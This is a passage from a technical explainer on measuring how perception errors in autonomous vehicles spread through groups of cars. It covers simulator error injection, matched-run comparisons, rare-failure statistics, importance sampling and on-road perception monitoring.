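The driving policy seems to matter more, but the two rows' fault rates aren't comparable, because the first is per hazard and the second is apparently per hour. The paper describes the gap between the rows as two orders of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of 12 to 17. The researchers also had no data on how often a late detection leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values. The choice of value hardly affected the runs that combined all the faults, because perception missed at most one hazard in 10,000, but it would matter more with a worse detector.

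A model like this is useful for deciding what to measure and improve first. In fast driving, misses between junctions contributed more to serious accidents than misses at junctions. At low speed, the order was reversed. But the model includes other traffic only as hazards that arise independently of what the car does, so it can't represent a hazard that B creates for C.

### Injecting an error into a group

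To find out what one agent's error does to the others, engineers can inject the error on purpose in a simulator:

1. Run the real detector on recordings with known true positions, and fit a model to its errors and its stated confidence.
2. Inject errors from this model into one agent, where the detector's output enters the tracker.
3. Run the whole group in closed loop.
4. Repeat the run with the same starting positions and random seeds, but give that agent the truth.
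5. Repeat both runs with errors in several agents, and again with messages cut.

The error model in step 1 needs the most care. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second misses a cyclist in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing her for a full second, or ten frames in a row, would be about 10⁻¹³. But if each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, that probability is 1.9%. An error model without persistence would leave out the failures that cause collisions.

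Errors can also trigger other errors. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled this for one car with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

rate of missed detections at time t = λ₀ + Σᵢ M ω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ₀ is the normal rate, and the sum covers all bad camera images at earlier times tᵢ. M is the average number of extra misses that each bad image triggers, and ω is how quickly its effect fades.

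They simulated three camera faults: raindrops that distort the image, noise, and sensor damage. They fitted the model to the first nine units of time, predicted the number of misses in the tenth, and repeated this 30 times. The average prediction error was lower than a constant-rate model's by 15% for distortion, 54% for noise and 34% for sensor damage. The constant-rate model is a weak baseline because it ignores the injected faults. The same formula could describe a group in which errors in A's messages trigger errors in B.

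An error model for one system may be useless for another. In *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Delcore (2026) tested two driving systems, UniAD and ST-P3, one car at a time. The 24 test conditions included bad weather, poor lighting and camera failures. When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy false detections.

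Delcore measured the harm with a score called Total Risk, which combines how soon an incident would happen, how close it would be and how severe its impact would be. Delcore also trained a predictor to estimate how much each condition would raise this score. Predictors trained on severe conditions worked well on milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions did badly on severe ones. Engineers who fit an error model only to mildly bad weather should therefore not use it for storms.

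For a group, the model must also include the correlation between agents' errors, because cars with the same detector tend to miss the same cyclists. The simulator must calculate each error from the current scene instead of replaying recorded errors, because B sees the street from a different place once it has braked.

### What each comparison isolates

Suppose A's position error again has a standard deviation of 0.6 m, but A states 0.3 m. Different pairs of runs answer different questions about it:

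| Run | Comparison run | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A has the error | A receives the truth | The whole effect of A's error on the group |
| A has the error and states 0.3 m | A has the same error and states 0.6 m | Overconfidence |
| A drives on the truth but sends the error | A drives on the truth and sends it | Spread through messages |
| A drives on the error but sends the truth | A drives on the truth and sends it | Spread through A's motion |
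| Three cars have the same error | Three cars have separate errors of the same size | Sharing the error |
| Messages cut, A has the error | Messages cut, A receives the truth | Spread without any messages |

Cutting the messages only in the run with the error would be a mistake, because it would also remove true reports, including some that might have prevented a collision. The separate effects may not add up to the total effect. For example, C may be able to cope with a wrong message or A's sudden braking, but not both.

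Using the same random seeds makes the pairs more informative, because the same pedestrians step into the road at the same moments in both runs. The runs still diverge for trivial reasons. A car that arrives half a second later may catch a red light and meet different traffic for the rest of the trip. Engineers can measure this background effect by comparing two error-free runs that differ only in a harmless change, such as moving one car's starting position by a centimetre.

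Testers should also count the pairs of runs in which the error prevented a collision. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 30 have a collision only in the run with the error, and 10 have one only in the run without it. The error caused or hastened some of those 30 collisions, but it raised the collision rate by only 2 percentage points.

### Measuring how far an error spreads

One simple measure is the number of agents affected. An agent could count as affected if it brakes much harder than in the matched run, or strays more than a metre from the path it took there. These thresholds should be higher than the background differences between runs. The full distribution of the number affected is more useful than the average, which can hide rare but widespread failures. An average of 0.5 affected cars could mean one car in every second run or ten cars in one run out of 20.

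Another measure is the probability of a second failure given a first. Suppose B and C each have a collision in 100 of 10,000 runs, and in 40 runs both do. C's risk is then 40% when B has a collision, but only 1% overall. The failure may have cascaded from B to C, or both may have missed the same cyclist. To separate the two explanations, engineers can repeat those 40 runs but give B the correct information, so that it avoids its collision. If C still has a collision in 30 of them, only 10 of C's 40 collisions depended on B.

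It also helps to know how many other agents each affected agent goes on to affect. If this number is R on average and stays the same at every step, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1 and the group is large. The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. When R is close to 1, a small improvement can therefore prevent most of the spread.

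*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) counts collisions between agents per 100 m of their combined travel. It counts two agents as colliding only if they overlap for at least three time steps, which filters out brief errors in their measured positions. Such rates are comparable only between groups of similar size and density. If every pair is equally likely to collide, going from 10 to 20 agents doubles the combined distance but more than quadruples the number of pairs, so the rate roughly doubles.

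### What closed-loop tests have found

Even with one car, a matched comparison can show how many failures come from perception. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a simulated car completed all 54 scenarios safely when it received the true state of the scene, but only 9 when it used learned perception. The controllers and scenarios were the same, so the 45 failures came from perception. A method that corrects perception while the car is driving prevented 33 of them. The remaining 12 involved errors outside the range that the method had learned to expect.

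Many closed-loop tests report a combined driving score instead of collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for Bench2Drive, a benchmark for single cars. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits another vehicle and completes the route therefore scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores at most 50.

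A driving test can score a system that hits an obstacle above systems that stop for it. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested seven driving systems one at a time, including in a passage between two parked cars that was sometimes too narrow. When it was too narrow, a system that pushed through and touched the cars scored 52.2 on average, while those that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. The paper proposes measuring separately how often a system attempts the passage and how often it gets through without contact.

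A safety score alone can be just as misleading. In *CoLMIN* (2026), a study of cars that negotiate with each other, the system with the best safety score had a very low success rate because its cautious rules made all the vehicles stall. Tests of groups should therefore report collisions, standoffs and completed trips separately.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, tested a simulated car that receives data from roadside sensors. They used only routes that the car had completed without violations when its perception was perfect. They delayed messages by 500 to 1,000 ms, or shifted the senders' positions by up to 0.6 m along each axis and their orientations by up to 0.6°. They report that driving violations tended to increase with perception errors, and that the data-sharing methods were not robust to these disturbances.

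Crowded junctions create more errors and more violations, so the link between the two doesn't prove that errors cause violations. Excluding routes the car would have failed anyway helps, but matched runs would be better. Only one car drove on the shared data, so the study doesn't show how errors spread between cars.

On recorded data, Guo and colleagues separated errors that sharing introduced, where the car had been right on its own, from the car's own errors that sharing failed to correct. V2X-ViT with cameras averaged 1.3 introduced errors and 6.0 uncorrected errors per frame.

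Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAST-V2X*, come closest to the full procedure. Their simulated car acts on messages that may be late, missing or wrong, while a "shadow" car with the same software acts on correct information. They blame communication for a failure only if the first car fails and the shadow car doesn't. They found no such failures in 100 ordinary traffic scenes without injected faults. But in 33 of the 79 scenes where they could compare distances, normal communication left the first car with at least half a metre less space than the shadow car.

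In another experiment, roadside units relayed traffic-light timings along a street so that a car could learn them well before it reached each junction. None of the 420 runs ended in a collision, with or without the relay, so the experiment can't show whether relaying prevents collisions. The relay did make driving smoother. With badly timed lights, an empty street and a radio range of 50 m, the car stopped an average of 1.0 times with the relay and 1.9 times without any messages.

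The shadow car has no physical presence in the simulation, which limits what the comparison can show about a group. The surrounding traffic reacts only to the car that uses the messages. If that car brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves, the shadow car drives through traffic that is reacting to the other car's mistake. To measure the effect on other cars, engineers need a second full run in which those cars can react to the car that has correct information. Wu and colleagues' categories also leave out cases where only the shadow car fails, in which the fault happened to help.

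### Failures too rare to wait for

A test without any failures supports only a limited claim. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

If one run fails, the total number of runs needed rises to about 47,000. *Defer to Plan* (2026) tested cooperative driving on 67 routes. By the same formula, 67 routes without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 4.4%.

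The runs must also be independent. Running 300 road layouts with 100 random seeds each gives 30,000 runs, but only 300 layouts. If one layout in 1,000 always causes a collision, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 does.

Road tests take even longer. To show that an automated car has fewer severe accidents than human drivers on German motorways, engineers would have to test it for about 390,000 hours without a severe accident. Popov and colleagues note that this much test driving is generally considered unaffordable before mass deployment. Companies therefore tend to start with a small fleet and expand if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from faults in single cars, but a small fleet can't reveal failures that only happen with many cars, such as the backlog of requests that robotaxis created in San Francisco in December 2025.

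Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs by making dangerous errors more common and then correcting for it. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [1 if run i fails, otherwise 0] × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the error in run i, p(xᵢ) is how likely that error really is, and q(xᵢ) is how likely it is in the test.

Suppose B hits the cyclist only if A's report is more than 2.4 m off in one direction. If A's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, this happens about 3 times in 100,000. Engineers could instead draw errors from a distribution centred on 2.4 m, so that half of the runs fail. To correct for the extra failures, they would count a failure with an error of exactly 2.4 m as 0.00034 of a failure. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is typically within about 7% of the true failure probability, while ordinary sampling would need 7 million runs for the same precision.

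The estimate is only as accurate as the error model and the simulator. If the true standard deviation is 0.8 m, the collision is about 43 times as likely as estimated, but the estimate will still look accurate to within 7%. If the engineers used A's stated 0.3 m, they would calculate a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and probably dismiss the risk. An unrealistic model of how quickly C brakes would cause a similar problem in a group, and more runs wouldn't reveal it.

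The method can also miss a whole type of failure. The test will almost certainly never draw an error of 2.4 m in the other direction, so if that error is just as dangerous, the estimate will be half the true probability. Shifting many errors at once can let a few runs dominate the result, because the weights vary so much. This can happen when engineers shift ten independent errors by one standard deviation each.

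Wu and colleagues' system can change a scenario repeatedly, favouring versions that came close to failing. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of these runs that fail can't be used to estimate how often failures would happen in traffic, because nobody knows how common such scenarios would be there.

### Monitoring on the road

No test covers everything, so cars also need to detect errors while they drive. Simple checks flag outputs that are physically impossible, such as a cyclist moving 10 m in a tenth of a second. Other checks compare the outputs of two modules, such as a camera detector and a lidar detector. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes detecting a fault from identifying which part of the system has it. For example, a disagreement between two detectors shows that something is wrong, but not which detector is wrong.

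In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose checking a car's perception against sensors on other vehicles and beside the road. The reports from these sensors also need checking. A car can use timestamps to reject old messages, but not to detect a wrong position in a recent one. The lack of a message doesn't show that no car is there, because a hidden car may have no radio.

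All these comparisons depend on the agents making different errors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) treats redundant modules as protection only if they are diverse enough. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of cyclists. If the misses are independent, comparing the detectors reveals 99% of one detector's misses. If 60% of the misses are shared, it reveals only 40%. With three agents, two that miss the same cyclist can outvote the one that saw her, and the monitor would then report the correct agent as faulty.

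A monitor can also cause harm by stopping cars too often. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that engineers should judge monitors by their effect on the whole system, since some prediction errors have worse consequences than others. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for a single car by measuring the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability.

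The third quantity needs particular attention in a group. If ten cars each make one false emergency stop per 100 hours, the group has one every ten hours, and each stop can force other cars to brake. Fog could also trigger every monitor at once and stop the whole fleet in the road.

To find errors that all the cars share, engineers need evidence that doesn't depend on the cars agreeing. One possible sign is a drop in the distance at which cars first detect cyclists. If that distance is normally 40 m but is now 10 m for many cyclists, the whole fleet is probably missing them until they are close. Engineers would need several encounters to notice this pattern, and it wouldn't reveal cyclists whom no car ever detects, because they leave no entry in the log.
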